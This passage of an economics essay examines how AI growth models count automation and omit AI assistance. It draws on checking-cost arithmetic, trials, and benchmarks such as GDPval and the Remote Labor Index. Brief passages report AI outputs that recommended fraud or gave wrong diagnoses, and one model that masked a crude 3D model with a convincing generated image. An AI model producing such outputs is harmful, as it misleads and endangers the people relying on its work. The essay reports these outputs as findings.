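The row for r = −1 describes the translator, who finishes a ten-hour contract in six hours. Under GATE's rule, her output would stay at 1 in every row and would remain capped until AI became a perfect substitute. The two versions agree once r is 1 on every task. Before that, GATE's rule gives less output at every stage, and human labor still limits output after r reaches 0, the point where that limit disappears in the gradual version. A modeler could bring the two closer by placing the threshold in the middle of the process, so that counting too little AI labor early on offset counting too much later. But then "automated" would no longer have the meaning it has in GATE's equations.

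The footnote also mentions only substitutability, but the weights matter too. If the weights were 0.9 for the person and 0.1 for AI, unlimited AI at r = −1 would raise her output by just 11%. AI that is a poor substitute for a person can be very useful to her or nearly useless, depending on the weights, so the gradual version needs estimates of both substitutability and the weights.

Suppose AI helped with every unautomated task as much as it helps the translator. GATE's quantity of labor would be 1.67 times as large, and output would be 39% higher even before the capital stock grew. If that gain arrived over ten years, it would add about three percentage points to annual growth. This would roughly double the world's recent growth rate of about 3%, but it is small compared with the growth rates GATE produces once automation is under way. The developers' claim is therefore reasonable when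 the question is whether full automation brings explosive growth, but much less reasonable for the years before AI can do many tasks alone.

### Growth at 30% and 40% automation

The production equations help explain why growth in the default run can pass 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. If workers can move freely between tasks and digital workers are plentiful, raising the automated share from 10% to 30% multiplies the quantity of labor by 1.9 and output by 1.5, before any growth in capital. The share rises quickly because the planner invests heavily, knowing what full automation will be worth. Potlogea and Ho report that the planner would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. They contrast this with the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centers.

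The launch post for *GATE* treats investment on this scale as unrealistic and attributes it to the model's simplifications. One simplification is the assumption that software can replace people in every task, including physical tasks that would need robots. This makes the model overestimate growth, while leaving out AI assistance and all technological progress outside AI makes it underestimate growth.

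Potlogea and Ho's more cautious run keeps workers in their original tasks and assumes investors see a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. It also makes research spending less effective, to reflect the fact that companies capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries. Growth at 40% automation is still 12%, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

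Assistance would matter most in this cautious version, where workers cannot move to other tasks. Automating 40% of tasks instead of 10% then multiplies the quantity of labor by at most 1.9, compared with up to 2.8 if workers could move, because the remaining tasks get no new people. Assistance helps in those tasks, and at the translator's rate it would multiply the quantity of labor by 1.67, almost as much as automating another 30% of all tasks. Potlogea and Ho concluded that growth accelerates more easily than they had expected, and counting assistance would strengthen that conclusion.

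### The same rule in a model of wages

GATE's developers say their automation process is similar to the one in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which uses the threshold rule to study wages. In that model, capital and labor are perfect substitutes on every task below an "automation index", and only labor can do the tasks above it. The index rises at a rate set in advance, so neither investment nor assistance can bring automation forward. In scenarios where AI can do every task within five or twenty years, output grows about ten times as fast as in the business-as-usual case, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. Korinek and Suh do consider people who work with AI. They divide all work into "atomistic" tasks, far smaller than those in O*NET, and argue that new jobs only recombine existing tasks. Someone who prompts a language model, for example, defines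 what she wants, writes a request, reads and evaluates the output, and decides whether to try again, all of which people did long before such models existed.

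## Whether splitting tasks more finely captures assistance

Korinek and Suh's atomistic tasks suggest a general defense of the threshold rule. If a person working with AI only recombines small pieces of work that people already did, a modeler can define tasks so narrowly that AI does each one entirely or not at all. Assistance would then be the automation of small tasks, and the models would already count it. Davidson relies on much the same idea when he treats any part of a workflow as a task.

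The argument holds only if every job done with AI's help divides into parts AI does wholly and parts a person does, and if modelers can make tasks as small as they like, so that they can draw the boundaries exactly where those parts meet.

Splitting tasks more finely works arithmetically, without a new equation. If we divide the translator's contract into ten one-hour tasks and AI automates four of them, she needs six hours per contract and finishes 1.67 times as many. The formula 1/(1 − x) gives the same result for x = 40%.

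Splitting tasks more finely also captures some real assistance. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a working paper whose authors include Neil Thompson and Martin Fleming of MIT, compares partial with full automation. In Krass's account in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, a firm that automates partially has AI do the work it can do economically and leaves the rest to people. If that work is split into smaller tasks, some of them are fully automated. For example, an accountant whose spreadsheet adds up the columns does not add them again herself, so a modeler can accurately treat addition as an automated task.

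### Errors in unknown places

The four hours the translator saved, by contrast, are only the difference between her total time without AI and her total time with it. AI drafted the whole contract, but she still had to check all of it, so no part of her original ten hours of work passed entirely to AI.

Suppose the contract has 100 clauses and AI translates 90 of them correctly. In hindsight, AI wholly performed 90 small tasks. But the translator can't tell which 90 until she has read all 100, so she can't leave any of them to AI. Cutting the clauses into sentences or words doesn't help, because she still doesn't know where the errors are.

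In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) divide work into small steps and give AI some probability of succeeding at each. To approximate a firm's costs, they imagine a prophet who knows in advance which steps AI will get right on its first attempt. Even when every check takes the same time, they can prove only that the prophet's cost is between one-eighth and 1.25 times the firm's true minimum. A modeler who counts the 90 good clauses as automated likewise assumes that the firm knows in advance which clauses AI will get right.

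Checking is also new work, because if every machine draft needs a reader, the need for checking grows as AI drafts more. Korinek and Suh could reply that people evaluated drafts long before language models, and translation agencies did employ revisers. But a growth model gives each task a fixed weight based on how much of that work the economy needed before AI, and nothing in the CES formula accounts for that growth in checking. Demirer and colleagues leave checking off their fixed list of steps. They treat the time a person spends prompting and checking as extra time needed only when AI performs a step. That extra time can cancel the benefit of the draft.

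### What it costs to divide work

A modeler can divide tasks without limit, but a firm has to organize its actual work around the division. *How It's Made* (Combemale, Ales and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats firms as choosing both how finely to divide the work and whether a person or a machine does each step.

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three tasks that require 3, 1 and 2 units of skill and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. A worker's hourly wage equals the total skill the job requires, so an employer who gives all three tasks to one person pays for 6 units of skill over 5 hours, a cost of 30. Hiring a specialist for each task costs 9. But if the first specialist needs three hours to hand over the work and the second needs half an hour, the cost of using three specialists rises to 18.5. The employer then does slightly better, at 18, by giving the first two tasks to the same person.

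These handovers are between people, and handing work to an AI may be easier. Demirer and colleagues think AI could also make handovers between people easier, for example by summarizing what the previous worker did. But the translator would still have to explain the context if she gave an AI one sentence at a time.

Dividing a job between AI and a person can also make the person's part harder. The economist Philip Trammell, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), considers programmers who have to debug code they did not write. Suppose a programmer used to spend four hours writing a program and four hours debugging it. AI now writes the program, but she debugs unfamiliar code at half her old speed. Debugging now takes eight hours, so she saves no time even though AI does half of her original tasks.

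In *Workflows and Automation*, Trammell generalizes the point. When doing one task teaches people how to do another, automating the first few tasks in a cluster adds little or no output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks then adds more than the first few did. A model with finer tasks but no such links would therefore overstate AI's contribution when the first tasks in a cluster are automated and understate it when the last ones are.

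### Steps that pay only together

Demirer and colleagues' theory centers on chains of steps that AI performs one after another, with a person checking only the final result. For example, an AI might find the data for a report, analyze them and write the text, while a data scientist reads only the report. The first two steps are "automated", because nobody checks their output separately, and the last is "augmented", because a person checks it. In this theory, a person must always check a step that AI performs outside a longer chain, so AI can automate a step only as part of a chain.

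If a check fails, the AI repeats the whole chain. The expected human time is the time to check the last step once, divided by the probability that every step succeeds. The paper's example has three consecutive steps.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI, step done separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
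| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

A manager who considered each step separately would give only the third step to AI, for a total of 35.4 units of time. But if AI performs all three as a chain, the expected time is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. The AI needs about four attempts on average, and each takes only four units, the time needed to check the last step.

This example counts against the argument for splitting tasks more finely. AI fails at the second step 70% of the time, so under the threshold rule it cannot perform that step. Yet the cheapest arrangement gives the step to AI, and no person does it or checks it separately. A model of the separate steps would therefore match what the firm does less closely than a model of the whole task.

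The example assumes that checking the end of a chain takes the same time however much of the work AI did, and that the check always catches a failure. A report probably takes longer to check if AI also gathered the data. The chain still beats the step-by-step arrangement if a check takes longer than the assumed 4 units, up to about 9.

The order of steps also affects how much time AI saves. For example, a workflow might have two easy steps that each take 8 units by hand, take 6 to check and have a 70% success rate, plus two of the harder steps from the table's second row. If easy and hard steps alternate, no use of AI saves time, and the work takes 28 units by hand. If the two easy steps come first, AI can do them as a chain in an expected 12.2 units instead of 16, and the total falls to 24.2. The tasks in a growth model have no order, so the model would give the same result for both workflows,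 however finely the modeler divided them.

The theory produces thresholds. In a two-step example, the firm switches abruptly to a longer chain as AI improves, when AI still succeeds at the harder step only about 42% of the time. But the threshold depends on how the work is arranged, and it would move if the neighboring step changed.

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Because O*NET does not record the order in which workers do their tasks, they had a language model guess it. They also used a catalogue of business processes that practitioners had put in order. In both, tasks done with AI appeared next to each other more often than expected by chance. In the O*NET data, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task immediately before or after it did, once they controlled for the type of work. Processes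 in the catalogue used less AI when the steps suitable for AI were scattered, but they found no clear effect of this kind in the O*NET data.

These are correlations, and the chains were short, averaging 1.45 tasks in the O*NET data and 1.16 in the catalogue. Since a person checks the last step of every chain, an average of 1.45 would mean that, by the paper's definitions, roughly 70% of the tasks AI performed were augmented and 30% were automated.

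Checking AI's work remains a separate human input even when Demirer and colleagues model many firms together, so such details may not average out across an economy. Under strong assumptions, they can combine the firms into one CES formula, whose inputs are capital, manual labor and the labor of people who check AI's work.

### When one weak task lowers the value of the rest

In a chain of tasks, AI's errors add time. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study work in which poor quality on one task lowers the value of all the others. The name comes from a 1993 theory by economist Michael Kremer, who took it from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The output's value is found by multiplying the qualities of all the tasks together, so halving the quality of one task halves the value of the whole.

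Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the mechanism. A worker divides h hours equally among n tasks and achieves quality a·h/n on each, where a is her productivity. If machines take over k tasks at a fixed quality θ, she has h hours for the remaining n − k tasks, and her quality on those rises to a·h/(n − k). Output changes from (a·h/n)ⁿ to

θᵏ · (a·h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

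Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. Suppose a job has four tasks, and the worker has eight hours and a productivity of 0.5. Before automation, the quality of each task is 1, and output is also 1. The table shows output after automation.

| Machine quality θ | One task automated | Two tasks | Three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.37 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.90 | 2.56 | 2.05 |
| 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.44 | 0.86 |
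| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

A machine with a quality of 0.6 is worse than the worker was, but letting it take one task raises output by 42% because she does the other three better. Under a threshold rule that requires AI to match a person, this machine would contribute nothing. In GATE, running more copies can make up for scarce AI labor, but running more copies of this machine would not improve the quality of its work.

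In the model, it can also be profitable to automate two tasks together but not one alone. Suppose the machine matches the worker's original quality, a unit of output is worth 1, and renting the machine costs 1.45 per task. Automating one task leaves 0.92 after rent, less than the 1 the firm earns without automation. Automating two leaves 1.10. The firm will therefore automate both or neither, even though the machine is equally good at each.

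The gains in the table are too large to take literally, because doubling the worker's hours in this model would multiply output by 16. Taking the fourth root of output gives the ρ = 0 version of the CES formula, in which doubling hours only doubles output. This shrinks the 42% gain to 9% but doesn't change the machine quality needed to break even.

Dividing a job more finely would not remove this dependence. A contract's sentences depend on one another at least as much as its sections do, since a term that changes meaning halfway through can spoil the whole document.

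### The second reader in Swedish breast screening

The large Swedish trial MASAI shows how much can depend on where a modeler draws a task's boundaries. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's full results, which cover about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to Lund University, software in the AI group scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

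The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader, which explains nearly all of the reduction. If 90 of every 100 mammograms are read once and 10 are read twice, radiologists do 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%. A modeler could record the result in at least three ways.

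| Task | What radiologists still did | Automated share |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of a mammogram | 56% of the usual readings | 44% |
| The second reading | Second readings of about 10% of mammograms | about 90% |
| Screening one woman | At least one reading for every woman | 0% |

The first two rows describe automation, and the finer-tasks argument works well for the workload. In the third row, AI only assists. The same radiologists could screen almost 1.8 times as many women, but the threshold rule would count no AI labor because a person still takes part in every screening.

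Even the finer rows are incomplete. In task terms, AI automated the second reading of mammograms with low or intermediate risk scores. Nobody could have listed that task beforehand, because identifying those mammograms required the software's scores. Deciding how many readers each mammogram needed was also new work, since previously every mammogram had two.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists also found more cancers in the AI group, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without AI, with no significant increase in false positives. If software had only replaced a second reader of equal skill, detection should have stayed about the same. The marks may have helped radiologists on the readings they still did, or the risk scores may have directed their attention to higher-risk women. The trial can't separate these explanations, because the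 AI group had both the marks and the scores.

Other trials are easier to classify. In ScreenTrustCAD, also in Sweden, researchers replaced one of the two radiologists with AI, and detection was at least as good. AI automated a reading, which was already a separate task. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, a single radiologist read each mammogram with or without AI support. Detection was 13.8% higher with AI, but the number of human readings was the same, so splitting tasks more finely would not capture the benefit unless the modeler could find some part of a reading that the radiologist no longer did.

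ScreenTrustCAD also found that AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist quoted in Willison (2025), says nobody has identified a task at which human radiologists beat AI, yet the number of radiologists keeps growing. He suspects that describing jobs as bundles of tasks leaves something out. The growth alone is weak evidence for that, since demand for scans may have grown too, and Davidson's milestones concern what AI could do, whether or not hospitals use it. But Narayanan also expects most people to say they couldn't list the tasks in their own jobs so completely that automating each one would automate the job. He thinks they would find such a list plausible only for jobs they know less well.

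### Where the argument holds

Splitting tasks more finely captures assistance when a person can hand part of the work to AI and not look at it again, and when the value of that part does not depend on who did the parts around it. A spreadsheet's sums meet both conditions, and the work of the replaced reader in ScreenTrustCAD nearly meets them. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *AI Adoption and Systemwide Change*, call an organization modular when its tasks are independent in this way. They find that AI makes decisions more variable, which causes difficulties when decisions in different parts of an organization affect one another. Modelers can therefore rely on finer splitting more for modular work than for a translated contract or a program that someone has to debug.

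In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) finds that estimates of AI's effects can be biased in either direction if they ignore how firms regroup tasks after adopting AI. Researchers therefore have to measure how jobs changed.

Where the argument does hold, it conflicts with how modelers set up the forecasts. If AI saved people a tenth of their time on a tenth of all cognitive work, a model with fine enough tasks would already have 1% of the work automated, the most that Davidson allowed in his random runs. If GATE's automated share included assistance, its long flat stretch at 10% would mean that AI did not start helping with any more work while training runs grew more than 200-fold. Modelers who want to count assistance as the automation of small tasks therefore also have to raise the early part of the automation function.

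## What an unreliable AI is worth when a person checks it

When a person can't tell in advance which parts of AI's work are wrong, she has to check all of it. Let H be the time she needs to do a task alone, V the time she needs to check AI's output, and p the probability that the output is good enough to use. She always spends V. If the output fails, she also does the task herself, which takes H. Her expected time is

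V + (1 − p) · H

Without AI she would spend H, so AI saves her time only when V is less than p · H.

Suppose a person needs 60 minutes (H) to do a task alone and 15 minutes (V) to check an AI's attempt. The AI saves her time on average if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. At a 70% success rate, she needs 33 minutes on average, a speedup of 1.8. At 90%, she needs 21 minutes, a speedup of 2.9. If she checks every output, the speedup cannot exceed H/V, or 4, because even a perfect AI would leave her 15 minutes of checking.

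The translator whose AI gets 90 of 100 clauses right might spend five of her six hours reading the draft and one redoing the ten bad clauses. Better drafts could then save her at most one more hour. Software that cut her reading time to three hours, perhaps by marking doubtful passages, would save two.

The formula treats a failed output as worthless, which is often too pessimistic. If the person in the first example could repair any bad output in 30 minutes, she would need at most 45 minutes, so AI would save time even if it never got the task fully right. But she also has to explain the task to the AI, and V should include that time.

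She could also have the AI try again instead of doing the task herself. If every attempt is equally likely to succeed, retrying until one works takes V/p on average. At 70%, that is 21 minutes rather than 33. But an AI that has failed a task once is probably more likely to fail it again, so the real savings would be smaller. Retrying doesn't change the ceiling of 4.

### Errors the checker misses

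No checker catches every failure. Suppose she catches a share d of them, and each one she misses costs E, measured in minutes of her time. The expected cost becomes

V + (1 − p) · (d · H + (1 − d) · E)

The table compares a perfect checker with one who misses a tenth of failures. Each missed failure loses ten hours, which the last column counts as extra working time.

| AI's success rate | Speedup, no errors missed | Speedup, a tenth missed |
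|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 70% | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| 90% | 2.86 | 2.27 |
| 99% | 3.85 | 3.72 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Missed errors raise the break-even success rate from 25% to about 61%, but AI still becomes useful long before it is reliable enough to do the task unchecked. People working alone also make mistakes, and a full comparison would add the cost of those mistakes to H.

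As AI becomes more reliable, the speedup from checked work levels off. With a perfect checker, cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% raises the speedup from 2.9 to 3.8, but cutting it again to 0.1% adds less than 0.15. When the person stops checking, human time on the task falls from about 15 minutes to zero, and output depends only on how many copies of the AI are running. The threshold rule counts the gain from this last step but not the earlier speedups.

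When to stop checking depends on how much time a missed error wastes. Without checks, the expected loss is (1 − p) · E. Checking saves time as long as V is below (1 − p) · d · (E − H), so in the example she should check until AI succeeds about 97% of the time. If a missed error wasted 100 hours instead of ten, she should continue until about 99.7%. AI could therefore be equally reliable at two tasks but ready to work alone on only one of them. This supports Davidson's expectation that AI will first automate tasks where a poor result does little harm.

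At the switching point, she gains nothing overall when she stops checking, because the expected damage from unchecked errors equals the cost of checking. Human labor on the task still drops to zero, so a growth model that includes labor but not damage overstates the gain from the switch.

### Checking only a sample

A person can check only a share q of the outputs. Her expected time per task then falls to q · (V + (1 − p) · H), and the ceiling on the speedup rises to H/(qV). In the 60-minute example, with AI that succeeds 99% of the time, checking one output in ten reduces her expected time to about a minute and a half per task, a speedup of 38. But about 0.9% of all outputs then go out with errors because nobody checked them.

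In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and that oversight loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

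While a physician approves every prescription, the AI is a checked assistant. If a consultation takes ten minutes and an approval takes two, one physician can serve at most five times as many patients. Reviewing every decision afterwards takes about as much of the physician's time, so the same limit applies, even though the AI acts without permission and some mistakes reach patients before anyone sees them. The number of patients can grow without a matching increase in physicians' hours only if physicians review just a sample of the decisions. A growth model should call the task automated at that stage, because that is when AI labor begins to replace human labor nearly one for one.

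The answer is different for a forecast of what AI *could* do, which is what Davidson's milestones measure. The same AI may go through all three stages without improving, and the state uses the early checks to find out whether it is reliable. If a physician found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the state could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 3%. After 500 prescriptions without an error, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.6%. AI may therefore be capable of a task well before anyone has enough evidence to stop checking its work.

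*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) sets an earlier threshold. It counts a subtask as completed by AI if a person performs only a brief quality check, as a supervisor would for any worker's output, but not if someone has to revise the work substantially. The comparison with a supervisor is reasonable, since checks that human work would get anyway shouldn't count against AI. But the rule should give a numerical limit for "brief", because even a three-minute check on a 60-minute task limits the speedup to a factor of 20, and that ceiling eventually matters in a model that lets AI copies multiply without limit.

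### OpenAI's test of professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of checking on realistic tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created its 1,320 tasks from their own work in 44 mostly digital occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared unlabeled work by AI and by a professional. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional on 47.6% of tasks.

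The AI worked unassisted in these comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated how much time an expert would save by trying AI first, checking the result and doing the task herself if it was not good enough. Her expected time is V + (1 − p) · H plus the few minutes AI takes, where V is the time to check AI's work, p is the chance that it is good enough and H is the time to do the task herself. The tasks took professionals 404 minutes on average, and graders took 109 minutes to review AI's work, so AI has to succeed on a little over a quarter of tasks to save time. The table gives the speedups for four OpenAI models, with the cost savings in the last column.

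| Model | Win rate | AI alone, no checking | Try once, then fix | Retry until it works | Cost advantage, try once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.18 |

GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as a professional, but an expert who checked that work and redid the failures would have been only 12% faster than if she had worked alone. With GPT-4o, she would have been slower than working alone.

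These speedups depend heavily on the standard for success. The calculation assumes the expert redoes every task on which AI did not beat the professional. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review GPT-5's losses, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only the tasks with those two ratings, GPT-5 would succeed on about 82% of tasks, and the speedup would be 2.2 instead of 1.12.

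About 3% of the losses, or nearly 2% of all tasks, were catastrophic, including wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues leave the damage from such mistakes out of their calculation. By their figures, a review that caught every catastrophic error would be worth its 109 minutes for that reason alone if the average catastrophic error did damage worth more than roughly 100 hours of work.

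Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the professionals by February 2026, and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. If parity means winning half the comparisons, and the times have stayed the same, trying the model once and then fixing its work gives a speedup of 1.28. A model that won every comparison would give a speedup of only about 3.6 if experts still reviewed everything.

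OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its later GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026), but its economists still use GDPval. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that larger gains on GDPval went with faster growth in business use of its most capable models. The relationship is loose, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 types of department, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Usage also doesn't measure how much users checked and repaired the models' work.

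### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring what the threshold rule requires. It collects 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. The share of projects that pass is called the "automation rate".

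At first, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The increase was fast, but Claude Fable 5 still failed on about five projects in six.

At that success rate, a freelancer who tried AI first on every project would save time only if checking a median project took less than about 1.8 hours. Even if checking took no time, the speedup would be 1.19. But Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes early successes concentrated in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, so a freelancer who used AI mainly for that work would do better than the average suggests. She might also save time by repairing a rejected video or floor plan, which the index counts as a complete failure.

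Some rejected work is not worth repairing. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, an Epoch AI researcher had Claude Opus 4.5 write an article for the organization's newsletter, then gave it about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. The result still had so many small errors that he preferred to rewrite it from scratch. He had spent V, which included writing the comments, and still had all of H left to spend.

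These projects are hard to check. In one, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a redesigned bathroom along with a convincing picture it had made with an image generator. A client would have had to open the model to notice the problem. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened and inspected the files, but it approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people approved 6.25%. At most about a third of the judge's approvals were therefore correct. AI checkers could lower V a great deal, but at that level of accuracy a person would still have to check what they approve.

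### Why one model scores so differently

GPT-5.2 matched professionals on GDPval, but its best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%. Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. GDPval consists mostly of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects include animation, architecture and 3D design, where AI has to operate specialized software. Evaluators often found the agents' work amateurish or incomplete, and some agents delivered corrupt files or drew the same house differently in two views.

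GDPval also gives AI more complete instructions than it would get in an ordinary job. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, and GPT-5 did worse. In an ordinary job, someone has to spend time working out that context before AI can begin.

The freelance projects are longer too, with a median of 11.5 hours versus 5 for the 220 GDPval tasks. But length seems to matter less than the type of work, because agents on the Remote Labor Index succeed about as often on long projects as on short ones. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GDPval suggests AI has large potential to assist workers but does not measure whether AI can complete whole projects.

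Epoch AI's tests on its own work show how far apart partial and complete success can be. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks such as graphic design and planning research. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The threshold rule counts the same amount of labor from a model that meets two-thirds of the requirements as from one that meets none.

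### How long AI stays in between

If AI went from nearly always failing at a task to nearly always succeeding within a few months, the assisted stage would be short, and leaving it out of the threshold rule would matter little. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI progress is this abrupt. The study used 6,648 tasks from O*NET on which a language model could plausibly save at least 10% of a worker's time. Models answered realistic examples of these tasks, and people with experience of the job rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view it.

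The scale separates assistance from automation. Answers rated 4 to 6 are useful after a person edits them, and answers rated 7 or higher are usable without edits. Across 41 models, 60% of answers scored at least 7. About half matched an average worker, and 27% were better.

The 60% is a success rate, not the share of tasks that AI has automated. If AI always succeeded on a known 60% of tasks of equal length, people could do only the other 40%, a speedup of 2.5. If it succeeds 60% of the time on every task, people have to check everything, and the speedup is 1.54 with the earlier values of H and V. The results look more like the second case, because success rates were between 50% and 69% in every group of occupations, and making a task ten times as long lowered the rate by only about 7 percentage points.

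Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%, with similar gains on shorter and longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues call this broad progress a "rising tide", as opposed to a "crashing wave" that suddenly makes a group of tasks feasible. Their prompts included all the information each task required, so success rates in actual workplaces are probably lower.

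They estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, AI that succeeds 70% of the time would need roughly seven to nine years to reach 97%, the rate at which the person in the earlier example could stop checking. Newer models may reach that rate sooner, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index nearly quadrupled between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. But even at twice the pace, the assisted stage would last about four years, longer than the three years that Davidson's model typically takes to go from 20% to 100% automation.

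## Models that count assisted work directly

In late 2025, Anthropic classified conversations with its chatbot Claude and found that people worked alongside the AI more often than they handed a task over to it. The threshold rule gives most of this assisted work a value of zero, but other economists have built models that count it. Some of these models treat AI as a way to cut costs, some as an adviser to human workers, and some as a system whose accuracy a firm chooses and pays for.

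### Assistance as a cost saving

Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) contains the best-known estimate of the first kind. It starts from Hulten's theorem (1978), under which a small fall in the cost of an activity raises total productivity by the size of the fall times the activity's share of spending. If translation accounts for 1% of spending and becomes 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.1%. The gain is the same whether a machine replaced the translators or helped them, so the translator's four hours count in full.

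Acemoglu's calculation for the US over ten years takes only a few multiplications.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 19.9% |
| Part of that work where using AI is profitable within ten years | 23% |
| Share of all work affected (19.9% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Average saving in labor costs on affected work | 27% |
| Average saving in total costs, since labor is only part of the cost | 14.4% |
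| Gain in productivity over ten years (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

He then lowers the result to about 0.53%, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn and later gains will have to come from harder ones.

The 27% is roughly the average result of two trials of AI-assisted workers. In Noy and Zhang's trial, professionals using ChatGPT needed about 40% less time for writing tasks, the same saving as the translator's. In Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's trial, customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved about 14% more problems an hour. People did the work with AI help in both trials, so Acemoglu's estimate is based on the kind of labor that GATE and Davidson's model leave out.

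The 23% is harder to defend because it comes from a study of computer vision, in which researchers estimated where replacing workers with a vision system would be profitable. An assistant that costs a few dollars a month can be worth buying in many places where a purpose-built replacement is not. If using AI were profitable for all the exposed work, the same calculation would give 2.9% instead of 0.66%.

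A bigger limitation is that AI's abilities stay fixed for ten years, so no tasks are added to the 4.6% and the saving on each task stays at the level measured in the trials. Even if AI did all the affected work for free, the formula would give a productivity gain of only about 2.5%. In GATE, by contrast, AI's contribution keeps growing with computing power. Potlogea and Ho attribute explosive growth in a range of standard models to the fact that AI labor can accumulate far faster than human labor. They contrast GATE's growth of over 20% a year with Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 2% to US GDP in a decade. Most of that disagreement is about how much AI will be able to do, which Hulten's theorem does not predict.

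Other forecasters have used Acemoglu's formula with different inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) draws on later studies of businesses that adopted generative AI and on Eloundou and colleagues' exposure measure. It counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. The framework allows for both AI that makes workers more efficient and AI that replaces them, but it estimates the productivity effect of each in the same way, from the share of activity affected and the cost saving.

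### What people save by using Claude

Trials cover only a few occupations. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would take with and without AI. Claude estimated that the average task would take a person about 90 minutes without AI and about 80% less time with it. Extrapolated to the whole economy, savings like these would add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labor productivity growth.

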